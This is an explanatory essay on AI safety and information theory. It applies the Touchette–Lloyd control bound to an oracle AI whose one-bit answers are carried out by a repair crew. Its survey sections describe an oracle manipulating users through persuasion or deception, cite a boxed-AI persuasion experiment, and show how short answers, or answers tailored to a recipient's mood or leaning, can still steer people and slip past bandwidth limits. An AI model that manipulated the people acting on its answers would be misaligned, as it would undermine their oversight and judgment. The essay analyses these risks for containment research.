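# What the Touchette–Lloyd bound says about an AI whose answers are carried out by people

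## The question, and the measures needed to ask it

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, so people or institutions have to carry out whatever follows from its answers. Suppose a water station has an old pump and a new pump in each of its two halls, east and west. One of the four pumps has failed, and the alarm does not show which. The repair crew may ask an AI system one question, and it can reply only "yes" or "no". The crew asks whether the failed pump is in the east hall, and the system replies "yes". The crew shuts the east hall, finds the broken motor, and lifts it out with a crane. By evening the city has full water pressure again.

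The reply had two possible values, so it carried at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The repair took a crane, a day's work and years of training. A result in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a wanted state, seems to support the inference that an AI has little influence if its answer is this short. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) proves that each bit a controller gathers about a system can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the controller could remove without looking. The paper's examples are a two-state switch and a chaotic equation, neither of which includes a person who reads the controller's output and then decides what to do about it.

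In the water station, that person is the whole crew. The crew is the recipient, meaning whoever receives the answer, decides, and acts. The answer channel is the AI's route to the world, which consists of sending one reply from a fixed set.

### Oracles and the people who use them

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. Part of the appeal is physical, since a system without manipulators cannot build anything. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early survey, adds a political appeal, which is that groups with opposed values would each want a different autonomous AI but could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. The survey rates oracles as strictly safer than AIs that act for themselves.

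An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can still be unsafe. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) notes that an oracle can influence the world only through its user, and early concerns focused on that user. People are open to social engineering, in which they are persuaded or deceived into doing things they otherwise would not do. They may also build a technology from the oracle's designs without noticing a hidden flaw, or come to depend on the oracle so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* cites an informal experiment on persuasion in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and other people played its gatekeepers. The gatekeepers stood to earn ten dollars by refusing to release him, but he persuaded them to do so in three of five attempts. Five games between humans are weak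 evidence about any AI, but they do show that some people who have agreed to refuse can be persuaded to give in.

An oracle's answer can affect the world even when it is honest. Suppose someone asks an oracle for the price of a stock one week from now. Anyone who hears the answer will trade on it, and the trades may make the forecast wrong or make it come true. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) concludes from this example that the influence of a question-answering system may be less limited than one would naively expect. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) simulates the effect with a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast. With a forecast, it earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicts, so a prediction of 6 produces a profit of 7.8. Armstrong and O'Rourke chose the percentages by hand, so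 the simulation illustrates the effect but does not measure it in real markets.

One natural precaution is to shorten the answer. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes allowing only "yes", "no" and "undetermined", because social engineering would then take considerably longer. Armstrong and O'Rourke base one of their designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, on a similar restriction. The survey also acknowledges that a narrow channel does not stop an oracle from steering people through the content of its answers. The proposal rests on the reasonable intuition that fewer possible answers give an oracle fewer ways to manipulate people, but it leaves open how much influence the remaining answers have.

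The length of a piece of advice does not alone determine its effect on a person, which also depends on who else hears it and what they can do with it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026), which still models an AI as an advice-giving oracle, describes a game in which a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places. Two players each choose a place to search. If exactly one of them chooses correctly, that player takes the treasure, worth 1; otherwise each gets 1/2. Without advice, each player's expected payoff is 1/2. If the AI reveals the location to only one player, that player's expected payoff rises to 3/4. If it reveals the location to both, each gets 1/2. The advice is one bit long in both cases.

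### Four measures of information

We need a unit to measure how much a message limits or leaves open. Information theory has several quantities for this, all measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

**Shannon entropy** measures uncertainty about a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If four pumps are equally likely to have failed, H(X) = 2 bits. If the probabilities, based on the station's records, were instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy would be 1.75 bits. A crew that asked about the most likely pump first and worked down the list would also need an average of 1.75 yes-or-no questions. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely.

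**Mutual information** measures how much one variable reveals about another. Write H(X|M) for the entropy of X that remains, on average, after someone learns M. Then

I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M).

A reliable answer about the east hall leaves two possible pumps, so I(X;M) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. An answer that is wrong one time in ten carries 0.53 bits, and an answer chosen by coin toss carries none. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit, however capable the system that gives it.

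An answer cannot increase uncertainty on average, although a particular answer can. For example, if a warning lamp lights when either of two independent faults is present, and each fault has even odds, the state of the lamp has 0.81 bits of entropy. A technician who learns that the first fault is absent has one bit of uncertainty about the lamp, while one who learns that it is present has none. The average is half a bit, which is less than the original 0.81.

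**KL divergence** (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

Before the reply, the crew gives each pump a probability of 1/4. After a reliable "yes", it gives the two east pumps 1/2 each and the west pumps zero, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 1 bit. KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the distributions are the same. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order of the distributions matters. If the reply is wrong one time in ten, the divergence of the crew's new distribution from its old one is 0.53 bits, and in the opposite direction it is 0.74 bits. The first figure equals the mutual information for the same unreliable answer because mutual information is the KL divergence of the distribution after a message from the distribution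 before it, averaged over the messages, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* set out.

**The data-processing inequality** concerns chains. Suppose A influences B, and B influences C, and A has no other route to C. Then

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B).

A later link cannot carry more information about the start of the chain than an earlier link does. Suppose the AI's reply is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and it reaches the crew through two people on bad radios, each of whom reverses what they hear one time in ten. Of the information about the original reply, 0.53 bits survive the first relay and 0.32 bits survive the second. Nobody further along can recover the lost information by analyzing the second version. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a sharper limit for this kind of relay. A link with a 10% error rate passes on at most 64% of the information that reaches it, so at most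 0.34 bits could survive the second relay.

The condition on the chain matters because the inequality doesn't apply when C has a second source of information, and a repair crew nearly always has one.

### Symbols, and two kinds of control

Five symbols describe the exchange between an oracle and its recipient.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the water station |
|---|---|---|
| X | The state of the controlled system before the answer | Which of the four pumps has failed |
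| M | The message the AI sends | "Yes" or "no" |
| S | What the recipient observes independently of the message | A noise that only the old pumps make when they fail |
| D | The recipient's decision | Which pump to open up |
| X' | The state of the controlled system after the action | Which pump, if any, is still broken |

The row for S shows how X, M and D can fail to form a chain. Suppose the crew heard the noise and knows that the failed pump is an old one. The message narrows four pumps to the two in the east hall, the noise narrows those two to one, and the crew opens the right pump every time. The decision D carries 2 bits about X, although M carried only 1. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, because D depends on S as well as on M.

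How X changes to X' depends on the response rule, p(x'|x,m), which gives the probability that the system ends in state x' when it starts in state x and the message is m. Touchette and Lloyd call this rule the actuation matrix in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), a longer treatment of their theorem. Their notation also differs from the table's. They write C for the controller's state, which is M here, and S for the controller's sensor.

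Control theorists distinguish open-loop, or blind, control, in which the control action does not depend on the state of the system, from closed-loop, or sighted, control, in which it does. Foam earplugs are open-loop because they reduce noise in the same way whatever the noise is. Noise-cancelling headphones are closed-loop because they sample the incoming sound with a microphone and emit an inverted wave to cancel it. Touchette and Lloyd give a throttle and a hand brake as examples of open-loop control.

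In symbols, the difference lies in how the message arises. Under closed-loop control the probability of a starting state, a message and a final state occurring together is

p(x) p(m|x) p(x'|x,m),

and under open-loop control p(m) replaces p(m|x). Open-loop control therefore means I(X;M) = 0, and closed-loop control means I(X;M) > 0. An oracle that replies "yes" to everything is open-loop. So is one that tosses a coin. An oracle whose reply varies with which pump has failed is closed-loop, even if it is often wrong. The label describes the message and nothing else: the crew can be looking straight at the pumps while the AI is blind to them. Nor does open-loop mean feeble, as anyone who has slept in earplugs can confirm.

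Touchette and Lloyd bound the entropy reduction, H(X) − H(X'). At the water station, where any of four pumps might have failed in the morning and all four certainly run by evening, the reduction is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Entropy is a sensible measure because a controller that brings a system from many possible states to one definite state must have lowered its entropy. In their original letter, Touchette and Lloyd call this a prerequisite of control and grant that control requires more.

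### One question, one answer, one action

The setting is deliberately limited to one exchange. The system starts in some state X, the recipient asks one question, the AI sends one message M, the recipient acts once, and the system ends in state X'. A result for a single exchange may not hold for a series, as an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke shows. Suppose designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, and they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. Each half comes from a list of safe messages, but nobody has checked the combinations, and some of them could be dangerous. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* repeats a proposal motivated by a similar concern, which is to reset an oracle after every question so that it cannot manipulate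 its users over many exchanges.

An analysis of a single exchange leaves out the early worry about dependence, which builds up over months of good answers. Persuasion, misplaced trust and self-fulfilling forecasts can all occur within one exchange, as can the simple case of a crew that hears "yes" and fetches the crane. The claim under test is that, within one exchange, the Touchette–Lloyd bound limits the AI's control of the recipient's decision, D, but not its control of the world, X'.

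## The theorem and its proof

The Touchette–Lloyd bound is the sum of two terms, one for what can be achieved without information about the system and one for what information adds. A railway junction illustrates both. Touchette's master's thesis, *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems* (2000), describes a signalman at a junction where two tracks merge into one. The junction can connect only one of the two tracks at a time, so the signalman has to know which track the next train is on, or it may crash. If both tracks are equally likely, that takes one bit per train. Four equally likely tracks would take two bits, and eight would take three. At some other junctions, the rails bring trains from either track onto the same line without any switching, so the signalman needs no information.

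### The inequality

For one message M and one change of state from X to X', the theorem is

H(X) − H(X') ≤ Δ + I(X;M).

The left side is the entropy reduction, and the mutual information I(X;M) is the information term. Δ is the open-loop term, the largest entropy reduction that any fixed message can produce, over all possible starting distributions:

Δ = max over q and m of [H(q) − H(q′ₘ)].

Here q is a starting distribution, and q′ₘ is the distribution of the final state when the system starts from q and the controller sends m regardless of the state. The response rule p(x'|x,m) determines Δ, so a cleverer controller with the same set of messages has the same Δ.

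*Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, illustrates the open-loop term with the 32 possible strings of five zeros and ones. In one example, every string turns into the same final string whatever the controller does, so Δ is 5 bits. No controller can improve on that, whether or not it observes the string. Someone who watched only the strings might wrongly credit the controller. In another example, one special message resets the string to a fixed value and all others leave it unchanged. Δ is again 5 bits. The controller has to know which message is special, but it doesn't need to know anything about the string.

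The entropy on the left side, H(X'), is the uncertainty of someone who has not seen the message. Touchette stresses that measuring a system does not reduce this entropy. A person who reads a thermometer becomes more certain about the temperature of a room, but the room does not change, and neither does the uncertainty of anyone who has not read the thermometer. Reducing H(X') requires acting on the room.

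The information term, by contrast, does not depend on how the controller got its information. Touchette gives the example of a controller that never observes the system but calculates the system's present state from a past state and the known dynamics. The controller's message still correlates with X, so the controller counts as sighted. An AI that worked out from old maintenance records which pump had failed would count as sighted for the same reason.

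### Why a fixed message is the best blind policy

The definition of Δ considers only fixed messages, although a blind controller could also pick its message at random. Touchette and Lloyd stated in their 2000 letter that random choice never helps, and their 2004 paper supplies the proof. If a blind controller sends message m with probability p(m), then

H(X') ≥ H(X'|M) = Σ p(m) H(X'|m) ≥ minₘ H(X'|m).

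The left inequality holds because learning M cannot increase uncertainty on average. The right one holds because an average is never below the smallest value in it. A controller that always sends the message with the smallest H(X'|m) therefore does at least as well as one that sends any random mixture of messages.

For example, suppose a switch is at 0 with probability 0.9 and at 1 otherwise, so its entropy is 0.47 bits. One message leaves the switch alone and the other flips it. Sending either message every time keeps the entropy at 0.47 bits. A controller that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin makes the switch equally likely to end at 0 or 1, which raises the entropy to 1 bit. The coin toss leaves the entropy unchanged only if the switch started with even odds.

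### The proof

The proof in the 2004 paper uses the fact that a sighted controller is equivalent to a collection of blind ones. On the occasions when the controller sends a particular message, m, the message is fixed, as it would be under blind control. The starting states are distributed differently, though, because the states that lead the controller to send m are more common on those occasions than they are overall.

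1. By Bayes' rule, p(x) p(m|x) = p(m) p(x|m). Among the occasions with message m, the final state therefore has the distribution p(x'|m) = Σ p(x'|x,m) p(x|m), summed over x. A blind controller that always sent m would produce the same distribution if the system started from p(x|m).

2. Δ is the most that any fixed message can achieve from any start, and p(x|m) is one possible start. Hence H(X|m) − H(X'|m) ≤ Δ.

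3. This holds for every message, so it also holds on average, with each message weighted by its probability: H(X|M) − H(X'|M) ≤ Δ.

4. Since H(X') ≥ H(X'|M), replacing H(X'|M) with H(X') can only make the left side smaller: H(X|M) − H(X') ≤ Δ.

5. Adding I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M) to both sides gives H(X) − H(X') ≤ Δ + I(X;M).

Equation 53 of the 2004 paper contains a misprint. Touchette and Lloyd label the maximum "closed" where they mean "open", as their statement of the theorem makes clear.

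The letter of 2000 contains an older proof that borrows from physics. Touchette and Lloyd there place the system inside a larger, sealed system whose total entropy cannot change. If B stands for everything in the sealed system except X, that is, the controller and an imaginary environment, then conservation of entropy gives

H(X) − H(X') = [H(B') − H(B)] − I(X';B') + I(X;B).

A blind controller starts with I(X;B) = 0, so any entropy the system loses must go into its surroundings. If the controller is sighted, I(X;B) > 0 at the start, and it can remove that much more entropy. The argument resembles the one about Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that cools a gas by keeping track of its molecules. But Touchette and Lloyd note in the 2004 paper that their results do not rely on thermodynamics or any other physical principle. The newer proof uses only probabilities, so it applies to anything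 that has states, messages and a response rule, including a rule that involves a person.

### Why the maximum covers every starting distribution

Step 2 of the proof works only because Δ is a maximum over all possible starting distributions. The 2000 letter does not state this explicitly, and defines the open-loop term as "the maximum entropy decrease that can be obtained by open-loop control". A reader could easily take that to mean the maximum from the system's actual starting distribution. The theorem is false under that definition, as Touchette shows with a particle in a box.

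Suppose the box is a row of 64 cells, and the particle is equally likely to be in any of them, so H(X) = 6 bits. The controller can send "left" or "right". If it sends "left", a piston pushes a particle in the left half into cell 1, but a particle in the right half escapes and is equally likely to end up in any cell. The message "right" has the mirror-image effect, pushing a particle in the right half into cell 64.

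A sighted controller that knows which half holds the particle has 1 bit of information. It always sends the right message, so the particle ends in cell 1 or cell 64 with equal probability. The entropy falls from 6 bits to 1, a reduction of 5. A blind controller that always sends "left" succeeds only half the time, so from the same start it reduces the entropy to 3.94 bits, a reduction of 2.06. If 2.06 were the open-loop term, the bound would be 2.06 + 1 = 3.06 bits, and the sighted controller's reduction would exceed it by almost 2 bits. Touchette finds that this version of the bound fails whenever the box has more than six cells.

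The controller's single bit removed one bit of uncertainty and also ensured that the particle was always where the piston could catch it. If the particle is certain to start in the left half, the message "left" removes 5 bits by itself, and the open-loop term has to include that case. Touchette notes that, for a known starting distribution, the maximum needs to cover only p(x) and the distributions p(x|m), because the proof uses no others. In the box, this gives an open-loop term of 5 bits and a bound of 6 bits, so the reduction of 5 bits is within the bound.

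*Proof Explained* makes the same point with a guessing game. If the controller guesses a five-bit string correctly, the string becomes 00000. If it guesses wrongly, the string changes at random to one of the other 31. Suppose that only two strings are possible at the start, with even odds. A controller that knows which one it is has 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind controller guesses wrongly half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48. If the open-loop term were calculated from that start, it would be −2.48 bits, and the bound would forbid the 1-bit reduction that the informed controller achieves. The true open-loop term is zero, which a blind controller achieves when only one string is possible. *Proof Explained* admits that this part of the definition took its writers a long time to appreciate.

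Specialists can misstate the theorem too. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) states it as follows: the lowest final entropy under blind control minus the final entropy under sighted control is at most the mutual information. If both controllers start from the same distribution, the box is a counterexample, since the difference is 3.94 − 1 = 2.94 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit. In the 2004 paper, Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as this difference divided by the mutual information and treat 1 as the best possible score, but the controller in the box scores 2.94.

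### A switch: one bit for one bit

The main example in both papers is a switch of the kind described above, called a controlled-NOT gate. The message 0 leaves the switch alone, and the message 1 flips it. A fixed message only relabels the two positions, so it cannot change the entropy, and Δ = 0. Any entropy reduction must therefore come from information.

Suppose the switch starts at 0 or 1 with even odds, and the controller measures its position and sends that as the message. The switch stays at 0 if it is already there and flips to 0 if it is at 1, so it always ends at 0. One bit of information has removed exactly one bit of entropy. The two sides of the inequality are equal, which proves that no smaller bound could hold for every system.

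Touchette and Lloyd then give the controller a faulty sensor. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the switch ends at 1 exactly when the sensor was wrong, and the final entropy is 0.47 bits whatever the starting odds. From even odds, the entropy falls by 0.53 bits. The message also carries 0.53 bits, so each bit of information still removes one bit of entropy.

The result is different if the switch was already at 0 nine times in ten. Its entropy is then 0.47 bits at both the start and the end. The message carries 0.21 bits of information about the switch, but the controller cannot use them to lower the entropy. When the sensor reads 1, the switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, so flipping it helps as often as it hurts. When the sensor reads 0, the switch is almost certainly at 0 already.

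Errors can also occur when the controller's orders are carried out. In his thesis, Touchette considers a switch that, with some fixed probability, does the opposite of what the controller orders. If this happens one time in ten, and the switch is initially equally likely to be on or off, a controller that knows its state perfectly has 1 bit of information but removes only 0.53 bits of entropy.

### A guessing game: four bits that look like one

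*Proof Explained* also works through a milder version of the guessing game, in which a wrong guess does no damage. A computer picks a five-bit string at random, with all 32 equally likely. The controller sends a guess. If the guess is right, the string becomes 00000. Otherwise it stays as it was.

The open-loop term is 1 bit. A blind controller reaches this if the only possible strings are 00000 and 11111, with even odds, and it always guesses 11111. The final string is then always 00000, so the controller has removed the full 1 bit. No other starting distribution lets it remove more, because always guessing 11111 merges only those two strings and leaves the other 30 untouched. The controller therefore removes at most 1 bit times the probability that the string is one of the two. When all 32 strings are equally likely, that probability is 1/16, and the blind controller removes only 0.06 bits.

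Now suppose the controller sees the first few digits of the string and guesses that the rest are all 1. The last column of the table gives the lower bound on the controller's information that an observer can calculate from the theorem, knowing only the entropy reduction and the open-loop term.

| Digits seen | Final entropy (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) | Upper limit on the reduction (bits) | Information an observer can infer (bits) |
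|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The first digits achieve very little because a guess based on one or two of them is still nearly always wrong. The last digit completes the information the controller already has and lowers the final entropy from 2.83 bits to zero, so one more bit of information removes nearly three more bits of entropy. The theorem allows this because its one-for-one limit applies to the total information and the total reduction beyond the open-loop term, not to each bit as it arrives.

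An observer who sees the entropy fall from 5 bits to 2.83 can infer that the controller had at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits of information. The controller actually had 4, so the inference is correct but weak. *Proof Explained* describes two ways to strengthen it. The first is to watch the guesses as well as the strings and use step 3 of the proof, which contains H(X'|M) in place of H(X'). For this controller H(X'|M) is 0.94 bits, so the observer can infer at least 5 − 0.94 − 1 = 3.06 bits. But an observer who already has a record of the guesses can probably calculate the mutual information directly. The second way is to change the distribution of starting strings. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the controller always guesses correctly and removes all 4 bits of entropy, so the observer can infer at least 3 bits.

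An observer can learn more from the game that punishes wrong guesses. Its open-loop term is zero, so when the controller that sees four digits removes all 4 bits from the strings ending in 1, the observer can infer that the controller had the full 4 bits of information. Success in such a system is better evidence that the controller had information, because blind control does badly there.

### When information goes to waste

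The entropy reduction can fall short of the bound for two reasons, which a rearrangement of the definitions separates:

H(X) − H(X') = I(X;M) + [H(X|M) − H(X'|M)] − I(X';M).

The term in square brackets is the average entropy reduction across messages, each measured from its own starting distribution, and step 3 of the proof shows that it is at most Δ. The last term, I(X';M), is the information that the final state still carries about the message. The total entropy reduction therefore equals the bound only if every message the controller uses achieves the full Δ and the final state is independent of the message. Touchette and Lloyd prove this in their 2004 paper for the special case of systems in which all messages reduce entropy by the same amount.

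For the controller that sees four digits of the string, the bound is 1 + 4 = 5 bits and the reduction is 2.17 bits, a shortfall of 2.83. Of this shortfall, 0.94 bits arise because a typical guess merges none of the strings that are still possible. The other 1.89 bits arise because anyone who sees the final string can often work out the guess. For instance, if the string is still 10110, the controller must have guessed 10111.

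How much the entropy falls also depends on how the controller uses its information. Touchette and Lloyd show this with a proportional controller, a common device that applies a correction proportional to the error it measures. Suppose a room's temperature deviates from its target with a normal distribution, and the thermometer's errors have the same spread. The reading then carries half a bit of information about the deviation. If the controller subtracts the whole reading, it removes the deviation but adds the thermometer's error, which has the same spread, so the entropy does not fall. If it subtracts half the reading, the variance falls by half and the entropy falls by half a bit, the most the theorem allows.

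The theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum reduction in entropy. A controller in the guessing game could see all five digits and guess the opposite of each one. Its message would carry 5 bits, but its guess would never be right, so it would do slightly worse than a blind controller. Touchette calls a controller "pathological" if it uses what it knows to randomize the system. A well-designed sighted controller can always match a blind one by ignoring its information and sending the best fixed message. But even complete information is useless if the messages have no effect on the system. A bad outcome can also have low entropy, since a switch that is certainly in the wrong position has zero entropy.

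### Repeated control

In some systems, every available action adds uncertainty, so a controller needs information just to keep uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd study the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic motion. The controller can adjust one parameter slightly, but every permitted setting still spreads nearby points apart. The open-loop term is therefore negative for the narrow distributions that matter here. At one of the settings they simulated, it is about −0.59 bits per step, so the controller has to gather at least 0.59 bits per step to keep the system's entropy constant.

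They tested this limit by simulating about 10,000 trajectories for each of four target points. With a sensor that rounded each position to the nearest part of a grid, the controller came close to the limit. With a sensor that added random noise, it needed noticeably more information than the minimum. None of the simulated controllers beat the limit.

These simulations apply the theorem one step at a time. A bound on a whole series of steps is harder to obtain because a controller with a memory can combine new information with what it learned earlier. Touchette acknowledges that his step-by-step extension leaves out memory and learning. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* calls the multi-step version very weak. That version shows only that at least one strategy keeps the total entropy reduction, relative to the best blind strategy, within the sum of the information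 gathered at each step. Other strategies may exceed that sum because it omits the correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports analogous results for the physical entropy of systems under repeated control.

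## Three places to put the recipient

Touchette and Lloyd describe control as three steps: estimating the state of a system, deciding what to do, and acting. Their model merges the sensor and the actuator into one device, the controller, to simplify the analysis. An oracle and its recipient share the three steps, so anyone who applies the theorem has to choose where in the model the recipient belongs, and the choice affects both terms of the bound. The recipient can be part of the system that the AI controls, the recipient's decision can be the entire controlled system, or the recipient and the AI can together be the controller.

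A panel of 1,000 switches shows the difference. Each switch is on or off with even odds, independently of the others, so the panel has 1,000 bits of entropy. The only way to move a switch is to press it, which reverses its position. The AI can send "wait", and the crew will leave the panel alone, or "go", and the crew will read every switch and press the ones that are on. The AI cannot see the panel and always sends "go". The crew then turns every switch off, and the entropy falls from 1,000 bits to zero.

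### The recipient inside the controlled system

To the AI, the crew can look like part of the equipment. The tracked state X is still the positions of the switches, and the crew's habits go into the response rule, p(x'|x,m). Under this rule, "wait" leaves the panel as it is, and "go" takes each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements to the same final one.

The message carries no information about the switches, since the AI would have sent "go" whatever their positions. The information term is therefore zero, and the open-loop term has to account for the entire reduction. It is 1,000 bits, and it could not be larger because the panel never has more entropy than that. The theorem gives

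1,000 ≤ 1,000 + 0.

The inequality is true, but it does not limit the AI. An AI that knows nothing about the panel can remove all of the panel's entropy, which is as much as an AI that knows every switch can remove.

The crew makes this possible by changing what a fixed message does. Touchette and Lloyd distinguish one-to-one transitions, which rearrange states and preserve entropy, from many-to-one transitions, which merge states and can lower it. Pressing a fixed set of switches is one-to-one, because panels that start in different arrangements end in different arrangements. Sending "go" is many-to-one, because the crew looks at the panel before choosing what to press. In their 2000 letter, Touchette and Lloyd remark that the controller of their single switch needs information only because its actions cannot merge states. A crew that can read the panel gives the AI an action that merges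 them.

A different crew could have the opposite effect. If "go" summoned people who tossed a coin before each press, a panel in a known arrangement would end up with 1,000 bits of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd call this a one-to-many transition. The AI sends the same message in both cases, so the message alone does not determine its effect on entropy.

The result also depends on which variables X includes. Suppose the crew writes down which switches it pressed. Before the work, the panel is random and the page is blank. Afterwards, the panel is in a known state, but the page holds a random list with 1,000 bits of entropy. The entropy of X falls to zero if X is only the panel, but stays at 1,000 bits if X also includes the page. This fits the older, physical proof of the theorem, in which any entropy that a blind controller removes from a system must go into the surroundings.

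The crew can be treated as equipment only if its response to each message follows fixed probabilities. Touchette and Lloyd allow random responses, but they attribute the randomness to a hidden variable that is independent of both the system's state and the controller's message. A recipient's mood can be that variable only if the AI does not adapt its message to the mood.

Suppose that on half the days the crew responds only to "go", and on the other half only to "please go". An AI that knows which kind of day it is can get the panel cleared every time, although its message carries no information about the switches. A fixed message works on only half the days and can remove at most 500 bits. If X includes only the switches, the bound seems to be 500 bits, and the AI appears to break it by removing 1,000.

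The mistake is leaving the crew's mood out of X. With it included, the message carries 1 bit about the initial state. The open-loop term rises to 1,000 bits, because one possible starting distribution is a random panel on a day when the crew is certain to respond to "go". The bound is then 1,001 bits, and the entropy reduction is 1,000 bits. An AI that tailors its wording to its audience is using information about the controlled system if the audience is part of that system.

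### The recipient's decision as the controlled system

The theorem can also apply to the decision alone. Let D₀ be the recipient's prior leaning, which is what the recipient would decide without an answer, and let D be the actual decision. The theorem becomes

H(D₀) − H(D) ≤ Δ + I(D₀;M),

where Δ is now the largest reduction in the entropy of the decision that any fixed message can produce.

Suppose the crew has to decide whether to start work on the panel today, and is equally likely to lean either way. If the crew is obedient, it starts when told "go", whichever way it was leaning. The entropy of the decision falls from 1 bit to zero, the open-loop term is 1 bit, and the message carries no information about the crew's leaning. A fixed order is enough, as it was when the crew counted as equipment.

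Now suppose the decision belongs to a manager who ignores orders but can be made to doubt. If the AI says "go ahead", the manager follows their inclination, and if it says "reconsider", they do the opposite. The manager's decision behaves like one of the switches on the panel, so the open-loop term is zero. To get the manager to start work every time, the AI has to know which way they lean, which takes 1 bit.

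In this version, the information term counts only what the AI knows about the manager's leaning. A perfect record of all 1,000 switches contributes nothing unless their positions reveal something about that leaning, as they would if the manager preferred to start work whenever the first switch was on. An AI that has read the manager's emails might have the full bit without ever having seen the panel.

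Touchette and Lloyd call a system perfectly controllable from a given state if, for every possible final state, the controller has some message that is certain to produce it. Both recipients meet this definition. With the obedient crew, "go" always leads to work and "wait" never does. With the manager, one message leads to work and the other does not, but which message leads to work depends on the manager's leaning. Touchette and Lloyd call a system "closed-loop controllable" if it is perfectly controllable and the controller can observe its state perfectly. An AI that can read the manager's leaning without error can therefore obtain either decision at will.

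Many recipients would fall between the two. Suppose a crew obeys "go" eight times in ten and otherwise follows its own leaning. Starting from even odds, a fixed "go" gets the work started 90% of the time and removes 0.53 bits of entropy. The open-loop term is the largest reduction over all starting odds. It is slightly higher, at 0.57 bits, and occurs when the crew leans towards starting about 62% of the time. Knowing this crew's leaning would not help an AI get the work started, since "go" is the best message either way.

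A message can also carry information about the leaning without changing any decision. If an AI finds out what the obedient crew wants to do and orders exactly that, its message carries 1 bit about the leaning, but the crew does what it would have done without the AI. The bound allows an entropy reduction of 2 bits, which is more than the decision's entropy, but the actual reduction is zero.

The word "decision" can also mean the complete list of switches that the crew presses. If the crew would have pressed nothing without an answer, its prior leaning has zero entropy. The answer "go" then raises the entropy of the decision to 1,000 bits, because the list now depends on the panel. The theorem still holds, but an upper limit on entropy reduction is not very informative about a message that increases entropy. The increase is not a fault in the crew, because its decisions have to vary with the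 panel for every switch to end up off.

### The recipient joined to the controller

A third option is to treat the AI and the crew as a single controller. Its output is then the crew's decision D, the list of switches to press, instead of the word "go". The tracked state X is again the panel. Any fixed list of presses maps panel states one-to-one, so the open-loop term is now zero, and all 1,000 bits of entropy reduction have to come from information.

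The total information in the decision, I(X;D), comes from two sources, which we can separate with two standard results. Let S be everything the crew observes or knows apart from the message.

1. The crew bases its decision on M and S, perhaps with some coin tosses, and has no other access to the state of the panel. By the data-processing inequality, the decision cannot contain more information about the panel than M and S do together: I(X;D) ≤ I(X;M,S).

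2. The chain rule for mutual information, which MIT OpenCourseWare also calls the Kolmogorov identity, divides the information in a pair of variables into two parts: I(X;M,S) = I(X;M) + I(X;S|M).

3. Combining these gives

I(X;D) ≤ I(X;M) + I(X;S|M).

The last term is the conditional mutual information H(X|M) − H(X|M,S). It measures how much the crew's own knowledge reduces uncertainty about the panel once the message is known, averaged over the possible messages.

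Write Δ_D for the open-loop term of a fixed decision. The full bound for the AI and the crew together is then

H(X) − H(X') ≤ Δ_D + I(X;M) + I(X;S|M).

For the panel, Δ_D = 0 and I(X;M) = 0. The crew reads every switch, so I(X;S|M) = 1,000 bits. Both sides of the inequality equal 1,000 bits.

The length of the answer limits only I(X;M), which is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, or 1 bit if the answers are "go" and "wait". The crew's part depends on how well the crew can see and how much it already knows, and shortening the AI's answers does not reduce it.

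The AI could also supply the information. Suppose it has a camera and sends the position of every switch in a 1,000-bit message, about the length of a 125-character text. The crew could then work from the message without reading the panel, so I(X;M) = 1,000 and I(X;S|M) = 0. The panel's final state and the total are the same as before, but now all the information comes from the answer.

The crew's observations can depend on the message. In the original example, the crew reads the panel only because the AI says "go". If the AI instead chose between "go" and "wait" by coin toss, the crew would learn 1,000 bits after "go" and nothing after "wait", so I(X;S|M) would average 500 bits. The message would determine whether the crew gathered any information, but I(X;M) would still be zero because the coin toss doesn't depend on X.

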